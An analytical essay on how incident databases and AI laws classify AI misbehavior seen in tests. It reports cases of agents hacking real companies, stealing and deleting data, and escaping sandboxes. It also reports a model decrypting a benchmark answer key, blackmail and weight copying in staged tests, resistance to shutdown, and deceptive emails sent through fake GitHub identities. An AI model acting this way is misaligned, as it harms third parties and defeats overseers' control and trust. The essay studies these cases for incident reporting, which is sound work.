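The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) covers the Opus 4.7 case. It lists Anthropic as the developer, Irregular and Anthropic as the deployers, and unidentified companies as the harmed parties. The four runs share one record because they affected the same company. The Mythos 5 case and the research model's case have separate records, 1628 and 1629.

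Naming Irregular and Anthropic as deployers follows the editorial guide because they were operating Claude in a real-world setting, though neither knew at the time that the setting was real.

The record depends heavily on Anthropic. It has 16 reports, but the newspaper articles among them mostly retell Anthropic's announcement, and the company that Claude attacked remains anonymous and has given no public account. The record's description also appears to be out of date. As of November 2026, it mentioned the stolen credentials and a database with several hundred rows of data, which Anthropic had reported in July, but not the deleted records that Anthropic disclosed in September. Readers who look through the attached reports could find the deletion in an abridged copy of the September report.

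The date is also a placeholder. Anthropic did not say when the Opus 4.7 runs took place, only that the earliest of its three cases dated from April, so the editor used July 30, the day of the announcement. The database lists the fourth case under September 2026, although it happened in January. A plot of these records over time would therefore show when Anthropic disclosed the intrusions, some months after the earliest ones occurred.

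The OECD put Anthropic's intrusions into a single entry, also labeled as an incident, with "Business" as the affected group. The entry has no separate fields for developer and deployer. It lists the cause as a malfunction, which is a loose description because the software did what its instructions encouraged, but harm from a system's use would also be labeled an incident.

### Where it happened and what it affected

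Unlike the blackmail run, the Opus 4.7 case caused harm, because a real company lost control of its data. The guide's presumptions against test errors and security demonstrations therefore do not apply to it.

The testers' badly configured network, which Anthropic originally gave as the explanation, belongs in the record as a contributing cause. It left an internet connection open, but the model chose the target, found a way in and took the data. The incident was therefore more than an ordinary engineering accident that happened to involve an AI system.

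These tests can count as incidents despite the further objection that customers would never have received the models in this form, because an incident need not involve a released model. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior. That helps someone judge how risky the public version of Claude is, but the company still lost its data.

Editors therefore need to ask separately where a behavior occurred and what it affected. The phrase "in a test" describes only the setting. It often implies that nobody outside could be affected, which was true of the blackmail and shutdown tests. Irregular's exercises were also meant to be closed, and everyone involved believed they were, but they affected real organizations. Testers choose the setting before a run, but they can learn what the run affected only by checking afterwards. In the January case, the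 check took more than half a year.

In follow-up work, Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of these runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30 percent. The simulated runs are much better evidence of how often the models behave this way than the original exercise, which was a single run. However, only the original is an incident, because it had a victim and the simulated runs could not hurt anyone outside the test.

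### Access, failed attempts and sandboxes that hold

The effect is harder to judge when a model gets into a system and does no visible damage. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1629* (2026), the research model stopped once it recognized a real company, but by then it had downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. It may also have stopped by chance. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. The record shows that a late stop doesn't undo an incident, but it doesn't settle whether access without damage is one.

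The two accounts that OpenAI's agents only read are a clearer example. Nobody has reported any damage to them, but when an intruder reads a private account, its owner loses privacy and has to change the credentials and find out what the intruder saw. That seems worse than an ordinary inconvenience, so such access should count as harm, though slight. The same reasoning does not apply to the roughly 9,000 targets that Anthropic's research model scanned while looking for a way in, because most of their owners probably lost nothing.

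Agents can also harm an outsider without stealing anything. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had seen some 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had not made the episode public, although it did at some point file a report with the European Commission (Fortune, 2026). The agents took no secrets, but they filled someone else's website with posts, which an editor could reasonably call harm to property.

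The UK AI Security Institute's case raises the question of how incident databases should treat failed attempts. Unlike in the exercises run with Irregular, the testers gave the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). UK AISI ran its challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The agents created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm.

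If a target's defenses or good sense stop an attack that could credibly have caused harm, the case should count as an incident under the AI Incident Database's near-harm rule and as a hazard in the OECD's monitor.

The activity arguably also caused actual harm. GitHub confirmed that it broke the site's rules, and the institute had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. Those users were in much the same position as the TaskRabbit worker, whom the database already lists as a harmed party. An editor who accepts that record would find it hard to explain why deceiving a software developer by email is different.

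One of the two actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same evaluation should be treated differently. The model exposed a server with attack material to the public internet, but its target was a machine inside the simulated network. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. A real attacker might have found the material, which is a reason to keep the finding as an issue, but no outsider came close enough to harm for it to be an incident.

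Finally, the developer's own sandbox may stop the attempt. If OpenAI's repairs in early July had held, the agents would have been just as stuck and might have searched just as hard for a way out, but Hugging Face would have had nothing to detect. A log of those attempts would count as an issue at most, because a planned barrier would have worked.

The outage on July 4 complicates this, because agents that never left OpenAI's network could still have damaged it. Incident 1604 already lists OpenAI among the harmed parties, so accepting a case in which the developer was the only victim would be consistent. Editors would need to set the threshold well above a crashed test server, or routine failures in AI laboratories would fill the database. An outage of a shared service, or agents reading hundreds of the company's secrets, would meet that threshold.

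## Separating elicited from unprompted behavior

Editors could also sort tests by purpose, regardless of setting or effect. This would separate elicited behavior, such as the blackmail, from unprompted behavior, such as cheating on a programming exercise. METR uses this distinction to decide which cases to collect, and laws in California and New York include a version of it.

The main argument for the distinction is that unprompted misbehavior is a better guide to what a model will do for customers. It happens during an ordinary task, without testers closing off the model's alternatives or rewriting the prompt until it misbehaves. The distinction also lets a database include cases without a victim while leaving out the many failures that safety teams provoke on purpose.

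### METR's catalogue

In June 2026, METR's catalogue had 44 cases of AI agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave that number in late July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so the 44 presumably include none of that summer's intrusions.

| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
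| Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview | 13 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 published cases happened in real use rather than in tests. In a system card, real use can include employees trying out a model before its release. An editor who assumes that everything in a system card is a test result would misfile some of these cases.

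METR's *Progress Report* (2026) scores each case on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception covers the steps an agent took to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier the agent stays within the bounds of its task, and in the highest it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier by how hard the overreach would have been for a human to carry out, or how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably.

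Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of these cases if companies applied it.

The catalogue is a poor basis for counting. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it considered cheating, and chose the 18 it thought most interesting after a quick, informal review. For the published cases, it had an AI agent search public documents and kept the cases described in enough detail. Nearly half of the catalogue therefore comes from Anthropic, whose system cards describe individual cases. A developer that published only rates of misbehavior would contribute no cases, however badly its models behaved.

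Published descriptions often lack detail, which METR says makes the cases harder to grade and interpret. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies the same problem in incident reporting generally. Public sources usually leave out an agent's written reasoning and browsing history, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent misunderstood a request or knowingly ignored it. METR's definition of overreach depends on that difference. METR also can't rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or did not disclose.

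Using a language model as a grader adds another uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.7 helped score seven cases from its own system card and 14 from the cards of two other Claude models. This overlap doesn't show that it was lenient, and it only placed cases within their tiers. But readers shouldn't rely much on small differences in score unless human graders agree with them.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the answer key

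BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic ran it on Claude Opus 4.6 to measure how well the model could search. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model stopped searching normally in two of the tasks, in one case after hundreds of failed searches. It reasoned that the question might come from a test, identified the test, then found and decrypted the answer key. It checked one of the two answers with a normal web search and submitted the other directly. In 16 more tasks it tried the same approach and failed for technical reasons.

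In March 2026, Anthropic revised the model's system card because an improved cheating-detection method had flagged 11 "unintended solutions" in the multi-agent version of the test. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. In the single-agent version, Anthropic found three more such solutions and marked them wrong.

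The Decoder reports a rate of 0.87 percent for such cases with several agents and 0.24 percent with one. These figures match 11 and 3 out of 1,266, so they apparently include every unintended solution that Anthropic flagged. The model decrypted the key and used it in only two tasks, or about 0.16 percent. A database record that gave 0.87 percent as the rate of decryption would overstate it by a factor of five.

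The case passes METR's test for elicitation, since BrowseComp measures searching and nobody built it to provoke cheating. It is less certain that the model acted *clearly* against its user's intention. Anthropic does not classify the behavior as a security problem, because it had placed no restrictions on how the model could search. But a benchmark of web searching is pointless if the model reads the answer key, and Anthropic itself called the solutions unintended. METR includes cheating on its own tests, so it would probably accept this case too, with low scores. The model used publicly available files, and The Decoder describes no attempt to hide what it did. (The one case that METR took from this system card may be a different one, because the card also describes risky actions that the model took without asking permission.)

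Under the AI Incident Database's guide, the case is not an incident. Atherton and McGregor's presumption against counting benchmark failures as incidents applies, and it is hard to name anyone harmed by an error of a quarter of a percentage point that Anthropic later corrected. An editor could file the case as an issue, since the same behavior could matter in a customer's work, or leave it out. The outcome would be the same if someone had elicited the behavior.

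The OECD's monitor labeled the story a hazard. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* explains that no harm had occurred but the behavior revealed a credible risk that AI systems might get around controls in real settings. This use of the hazard definition is reasonable, though loose because the model did not get around any control that Anthropic had placed on it. The explanation also calls the behavior a "misuse of the system", although nobody misused Claude.

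The blackmail test received the same hazard label. Someone who searches the monitor for hazards will therefore find both behavior that testers worked hard to provoke and behavior that surprised them, and will have to read the articles to tell them apart.

### The exception in California's law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

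- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them without authorization, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
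- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Deceiving the developer is the only one of these that can count without any harm. The law requires that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without that exception, a developer that hired testers to look for scheming might have to file a report whenever they found some. The exception would probably cover Apollo Research's warning about an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, for example.

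The exception applies only to deceiving the developer, so the developer would still have to report a death caused by an elicited behavior. The words "this behavior" narrow the exception further. Suppose a developer tests how well a model can hack, and the model hides its activity from the developer's monitors. The test was built to elicit hacking, not deception, so on a natural reading the exception does not apply. The developer might respond that a test run with the safeguards off is meant to elicit anything the model can do. The definition doesn't settle this question, which could matter a great deal after the intrusions of 2026.

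The BrowseComp case would not be reportable under California's law, even though nobody elicited the behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 did not deceive Anthropic to escape its monitoring, and reading an answer key does not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The law therefore covers far less than METR's catalogue, although the two have similar rules about elicitation.

### New York and the European Union

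New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California's law, including the exception for elicited deception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the exception is in the amended act.

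New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after it determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, while California allows 15 days from discovery. In both states, developers must report an imminent risk of death or serious injury to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report in New York faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

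The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, so it makes no exception for elicited behavior. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Wei and Heim note that Article 73 requires companies to report serious incidents to national regulators. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the European Commission's AI Office.

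A voluntary code of practice for those developers sets deadlines that vary with the harm. For example, they have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a model copying out its own weights. If a model really did this during a test, the developer would still have to report it, whatever the test's purpose. Claude Opus 4 copied its weights in a scenario that Anthropic had staged, so there was presumably no breach to report.

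The table compares the five approaches.

| Rule | Must there be harm? | Does it exclude tests built to elicit the behavior? | BrowseComp case |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's catalogue | No | Yes | Probably included |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, or near harm | No, but most such tests fail on harm | Not an incident, possibly an issue |
| OECD's monitor | Not for a hazard | No | Hazard |
| California and New York | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | Only for deceiving the developer | Not reportable |
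| EU AI Act | Yes | No | Not reportable |

### What regulators receive and what the public sees

In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office's reporting form must have fields for the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports. The office may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law exempts the reports from public records requests.

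From 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York will do the same from 2028 through a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and it also exempts individual reports from disclosure. The yearly reports will be of little use to the AI Incident Database, whose editors need a specific event and an identifiable system.

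The secrecy is meant to make companies more willing to share information. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few serve both learning and accountability, because companies are less willing to volunteer information to an agency that might fine them. But the two state laws impose penalties and keep the reports confidential, so outsiders cannot learn much from a report or hold the company to account for what is in it.

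California law requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model, and it may do so in a system card. If those assessments include tests for deception, the elicited behavior appears in a public document, with redactions where necessary. But if a model deceived its developer without being set up to do so, the report would be confidential, so the public could read more about elicited deception than about unprompted deception.

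Companies often publish more than they have to. Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to release so much detail about the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI told the European Commission about the German wiki, while the public learned of it only from outside researchers. A database that relies on public sources will miss such a case unless the company or someone else makes it public.

### Objections to the criterion

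Testers can provoke misbehavior without meaning to. When hundreds of searches fail to answer a benchmark question, a model becomes more likely to look for another way to get the answer, even though the benchmark's designers only wanted a hard question. Mitchell makes a similar complaint about the 2026 intrusions in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." On this view, calling the behavior unprompted or the agents rogue hides the decisions of the people who gave them the task and left the environment open.

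Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, also faults the agents in these incidents for repeatedly taking routes their operators had not authorized when those routes looked useful. This seems to explain the worst cases better than the instructions do. An instruction to hack a test machine explains why a model was hacking, but not why it continued after recognizing that its target was a real company. Editors should therefore compare the behavior with the request in detail and label as unprompted only the parts that the prompt neither asked for nor hinted at.

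Prompts can encourage a behavior to varying degrees without requesting it. Anthropic did not ask Claude Opus 4 to lock anyone out of a computer system, but its instruction to "take initiative" made drastic action more likely. In such cases, quoting the instruction in the record is more useful than a yes-or-no label for whether the behavior was elicited.

Intentions are also hard to verify. The developer knows best why it built a test, but the state laws give it a reason to say the test was meant to elicit deception, since it may then have nothing to report. An outside evaluator might know if that description is false, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's law does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making reports.

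Editors and regulators can avoid much of this difficulty by looking at the test's design and ignoring what its designers say they intended. A test's instructions and scoring method usually reveal its purpose. BrowseComp awards points for correct answers, while Anthropic's blackmail test counts threats. If the instructions and scoring method were written down before the run, a developer can't easily give a different account of the purpose afterwards. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

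This works less well for broad audits. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 partly through automated audits that covered thousands of transcripts and looked for misaligned behavior in general. Such an audit is designed to elicit misbehavior, but perhaps not the particular kind that it finds.

Somebody outside the company must also be able to see the documents. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. METR wants them to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves, according to The Decoder. OpenAI gave two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research access to information about the break-in over six days, and they published a 91-page report. OpenAI gave this access voluntarily, so a company with a weaker case could refuse.

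The most serious objection is that elicited behavior may reveal the greater danger. METR found that agents routinely deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them, but it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario. A catalogue that excludes such scenarios will therefore include many cases of cheating but none of the behavior that most worries many safety researchers. If a model would seize power only in rare circumstances, testers have to create those circumstances rather than wait for them to occur in real use.

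This objection is right about the danger, but it doesn't show that elicited results should be recorded as incidents. When a carmaker crashes a car into a wall in a test and the fuel tank bursts, nobody adds the crash to the road accident statistics, even though the burst tank may be more important than most of the accidents in them. An elicited result is likewise evidence of a defect, whereas an unprompted case is evidence that something has already gone wrong without anyone arranging it. Readers need to know which of these a record describes. Neither is always more serious; the BrowseComp case, for example, was unprompted but trivial.

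Excluding elicited behavior from a catalogue like METR's is reasonable only if the test results are kept and used elsewhere. METR considered companies' red-teaming in its wider assessment of risk, although it gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. A general database would do better to record each test's purpose in a field than to use it to decide which cases to include. An editor who rejected every elicited case would have to leave out an intrusion that testers deliberately provoked, even if a real company lost its data.

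## Coding realism and deployment status

The AI Incident Database already has a field that looks as if it could identify laboratory tests, because it records whether a harm arose before or after a system's deployment. The field belongs to a taxonomy that MIT researchers developed to sort the AI risks described in papers and reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to apply this taxonomy to the whole database.

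### Entity, intent and timing

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines three fields that describe how a risk comes about:

- **Entity** is the main cause. It can be an AI system's own decision or action, a human choice such as poor training data or misuse, or something else.
- **Intent** is intentional if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal, and unintentional if it was unexpected. "Other" covers unclear cases.
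- **Timing** is pre-deployment, post-deployment or other. MIT's researchers take deployment to begin when end users, and not only developers, are using the product.

In July 2026 these codes covered 988 incidents. The language model had marked 958 as post-deployment, 22 as pre-deployment and 8 as other.

Intent is awkward to code for a test because the definition doesn't specify whose goal matters. Anthropic built the blackmail scenario to see whether Claude Opus 4 would misbehave, and the model wrote its threat to avoid being replaced, but Anthropic didn't want a model that blackmails people. If the entity is AI, the relevant goal is presumably the model's. The coder then has to infer what a language model was trying to achieve, the kind of inference Summerfield and colleagues warned about.

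Timing has a different problem, because a test of a released model gets the same code as a case in which the model harmed a customer. Customers were already using OpenAI's o3 when Palisade Research tested whether it would resist shutdown, so the correct code is post-deployment. But no customer took part in the test, in which researchers gave the model math problems and a shutdown script in a closed environment. Coding the test as pre-deployment would separate it from harm to customers, but would also wrongly imply that OpenAI had not yet released o3. "Other" does not fit either, because it is for risks without a clear time, and the test clearly took place after release.

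The field uses a single value to record both whether the model was available to users and whether the run took place in a simulation or among real people and systems, although these vary independently.

| | Simulation | Real people or systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Unreleased model** | Claude Opus 4 blackmail | GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker |
| **Released model** | o3 shutdown | A chatbot that gives a customer harmful advice |

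The timing field gives each row a single code, so a threat to a fictional engineer gets the same code as a lie to a real worker. Whether the AI Incident Database can accept these cases as incidents depends on the difference between them.

Georgetown's CSET had already separated deployment status from test conditions. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page lists one question about whether the system had been deployed or sold to users, and four about tests. The four cover tests by producers or researchers and tests by users, each in controlled or operational conditions. Controlled conditions include an isolated computer system or a test track for autonomous cars, while operational conditions closely resemble real use. Under this scheme, o3 would correctly get a yes for deployment and a yes for a researchers' test in controlled conditions.

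The coding instructions on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page need correcting, however. On the question about producers' tests in *operational* conditions, coders should answer both yes and no if the test took place in *controlled* conditions. On the question about users' tests in controlled conditions, they should answer no if the conditions were "controlled or non-controlled", which rules out every test. These are probably copying errors, and a careful coder would guess what CSET meant. But CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents, so the database can't show how coders would handle the 2026 cases.

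The database's standard incident form has no field for release status or run setting either. Atherton and McGregor's guide allows an optional editor's note, and an editor can mention a test in the description, as the editor who wrote Incident 1627 did. Readers can find the information there, but they can't filter searches by it. As of November 2026, the AI Incident Database showed no MIT codes for that incident.

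### A record whose codes changed

An incident's codes can also change without any change in the facts. In April 2025, the AI Incident Database page for Incident 498, the record of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker, listed the timing as post-deployment and the subdomain as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". By August 2026, the database listed the timing as pre-deployment and the subdomain as "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

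The description, the listed parties, the two attached reports and the codes for entity (AI) and intent (intentional) were the same on both dates. The later page labels the codes "Machine-Classified" but doesn't explain the change. A new model or a revised prompt could have caused it, or the same model could have given a different answer on a second run.

The new timing code is correct, since the Alignment Research Center tested an early version of GPT-4. The old code is understandable, though, because The Telegraph's article begins by reporting that "the newest version of ChatGPT" had tricked a human, which sounds like a product already in use.

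It is harder to say whether the new subdomain is better. "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" fits what happened to the worker, but its domain is "Malicious Actors & Misuse", and its definition describes people who use AI to gain an advantage over others. The record lists AI as the main cause, so it is filed under malicious actors without identifying one. The old subdomain covers systems that act against ethical standards or their designers' goals, sometimes through deception. That fits the lie better, although the model was pursuing the task its testers had set. A third subdomain, for AI with dangerous capabilities, lists deception and self-proliferation, and the test was meant to find out whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources.

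All three are defensible, and the coder may choose only one. The coder would face the same choice with the blackmail test, because the definition of the fraud subdomain mentions blackmail. A researcher who searched for AI systems pursuing their own goals would have found Incident 498 in April 2025 but not in August 2026. Anyone who relies on these codes should therefore record the date they read them.

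### Twenty-one articles about one announcement

The OECD's monitor makes its labels easier to check by showing a label and an explanation for every article. In April 2026, it grouped 21 articles under the event *Anthropic Restricts Release of Claude Mythos AI Over Cybersecurity Risks*. It labeled 14 of them "hazard", two "incident" and five "complementary information", its category for context and follow-up news. It classified the event as a whole as a hazard.

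Some of the variation reflects real differences between the articles. One is about falling share prices at Indian technology companies, one about which of Anthropic's competitors could join its defensive program, and one about cooperation across the security industry. None is mainly about a danger from the model, so "complementary information" is a reasonable label for all three.

Other labels are inconsistent. On April 9, two Arabic news sites, اليوم السابع and الإمارات نيوز, ran articles about the defensive program with almost the same headline. The monitor's explanations for both labels mention that hackers had misused AI models in the past. It labeled the first article "incident" because it treated the misuse as actual harm, and the second "complementary information" because it treated the misuse as background. The second label is better, because the earlier attacks were separate events.

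The other "incident" label, for an article from Asharq News, rests on mistaking the security flaws that Claude Mythos found for harm that had already happened, though the label's explanation also describes them as harmful "if exploited". Explanations for other articles correctly describe the same flaws as a risk. An article from the Indian broadcaster TV9 Bharatvarsh, whose headline said the model could hack any software, was labeled "complementary information" on the grounds that it described no plausible future harm. But an article in the newspaper Hindustan with a very similar headline was labeled "hazard".

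That makes three doubtful labels out of 21. The explanations show only what the classifier took from each article, so the full texts may differ more than the explanations suggest. These labels didn't affect the result, because hazards were two-thirds of the total. A majority vote protects a heavily covered event from a few odd labels, but it gives much less protection to an event with only two or three articles.

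None of the labels records the setting in which the model ran. One Hindi article about the model's conduct during testing, including how it broke out of containment, got the same label as articles about what criminals might do with the model after release.

### What MIT's pilot measured

MIT has since tested how well language models apply its codes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded ten incidents, using only the reports in the AI Incident Database. They discussed their disagreements and agreed on a code for each item. Eight language models coded the same incidents, and MIT compared their codes with the reviewers' consensus.

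For codes with a natural order, such as the severity of a harm, MIT measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic treats a small disagreement as less serious than a large one and corrects for agreement by chance. It can be written as:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between paired ratings) ÷ (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers rate four incidents from 1 (minor) to 4 (severe). The first reviewer gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second gives 1, 2, 4 and 3. The squared differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. The chance value is the average squared difference over all 16 pairings of a rating from the first reviewer with a rating from the second, which is 2.5. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.8.

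If the second reviewer instead gives 4, 2, 3 and 1, the reviewers still agree exactly on two of the four incidents but give opposite ratings to the other two. The average squared difference rises to 4.5, and kappa falls to 1 − 4.5/2.5, or −0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

MIT's two reviewers had a kappa of 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act, which count as "fair" and "moderate" on a common scale. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the reviewers could have agreed on more than 31 percent of the severity ratings. They rated each incident separately for ten types of harm, and most incidents presumably involve only a few. If most ratings are at the bottom of the scale, chance agreement is high, and a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply.

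The results for entity, intent and timing look better, but the comparison favors the models. MIT measured these by the share of exact matches, and all eight models matched the consensus comfortably more often than the two reviewers had matched each other. When two reviewers disagree, their consensus will usually be one of their two answers, so each reviewer matches the consensus more often than they match each other. If they agreed on 60 percent of items and the consensus took each one's answer in half of the disagreements, each would match the consensus 80 percent of the time. A model that scored 70 percent would beat the 60 percent baseline and still match the consensus less often than either reviewer.

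MIT also combined the three fields into one score, based on 30 ratings. A model could do well on that score without being able to recognize a pre-deployment test. A model that always answered "post-deployment" would match 97 percent of the database's timing codes. A random sample of ten incidents would have about an 80 percent chance of including no pre-deployment case. MIT chose its ten to cover different kinds of risk, not different stages of deployment, so its sample may well have contained none.

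Ten incidents are too few to settle much. For the fields with one rating per incident, a single changed answer moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points. If two reviewers agreed on seven incidents out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true rate of agreement would run from about 35 to 93 percent. The severity result is based on 100 ratings, but these came from the same two people reading the same ten sets of reports, so they provide much less evidence than 100 independent ratings would.

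The pilot found a clear weakness in coding the EU risk level. Four of the eight models had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. After MIT added five clarifications to the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies. But Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed the clarifications after reading each model's reasoning about these ten incidents, and MIT tested them on the same ten, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. MIT plans to hold some incidents back in a larger study.

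The models also differed in how often they repeated their answers when MIT ran them three times on the same incident. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least, averaging 69 percent. This inconsistency could explain a change like the one in Incident 498. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a new model and prompt, so more codes will probably change.

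The pilot's five taxonomies cover harm severity, EU risk level, cause, domain and subdomain. None has a realism field, so the pilot did not test one. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* page, the severity scale has since expanded to 13 types of harm, and psychological harm is one of the three additions. That type is the most relevant to a blackmail threat, but the pilot provides no evidence of how reliably anyone can rate it.

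### Ways to judge a scenario's realism

Researchers who build tests measure realism, and a database could borrow their methods. The simplest method is to ask for ratings. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, created 400 scenarios to study scheming and had a language model rate the realism of 200 of them from 1 (unrealistic) to 4 (highly realistic). The criteria covered feasibility (whether an agent could carry out the task with the tools provided) and plausibility (whether the situation fits real-world practice). The average rating was 3.21.

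Qwen3-32B, the model that gave these ratings, had also written some of the scenarios, so the human ratings are more informative. People who rated 40 scenarios gave an average of 3.88 for the plausibility of the agent's role but only 2.70 for whether the task could be solved, a difference that the overall average hides. The blackmail scenario might also get a good overall average, because companies do let AI agents read email. Its weak point is the coincidence of an affair, a deadline and a lack of alternatives, which critics care about much more than whether the office is believable.

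*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports an overall realism score of 4.10 out of 5 from 100 AI specialists, with five raters for each scenario. Plausibility scored lower, at 3.86, partly because some scenarios were deliberate attacks on the model. *SchemeArena* uses a different scale and criteria, so an editor couldn't put the two papers' scores in one field and compare them.

A second method checks realism while the test is running. In Petri, an open-source tool, an auditor model simulates the users and software around another model and tries to bring out misbehavior. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, which reviews each of the auditor's actions before the tested model sees it and sends back any that seem too implausible for the auditor to rewrite. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains that the classifier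 scores each action against detailed instructions and compares the score with a threshold.

Anthropic designed the classifier to correct only some kinds of unrealistic detail. The auditor can fix faults in the simulated environment, such as a user who behaves oddly or software that gives inconsistent replies. The classifier should keep unusual authority, access to secrets or conflicting goals, because these may be the purpose of the test. In the blackmail test, it might correct a badly formatted email but should keep the affair. A scenario can therefore pass the check and still be very unlikely to occur.

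The boundary between the two kinds of detail is often unclear, and Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier sometimes intervenes too much or too little. On Claude models, the classifier and a set of rewritten scenarios together reduced stated evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3 percent, and the classifier alone reduced it by 37.2 percent. Anthropic had no firm evidence about awareness that models don't state.

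The changes also had the side effect of making opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models did not detect them. A lower rate of misbehavior in a more realistic test could therefore mean that the model did not detect the opportunity.

An editor can't assume that a test used the realism filter just because the developer used Petri. The filter is off by default in *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' version of the tool. When users turn it on, the minimum score defaults to 0.6.

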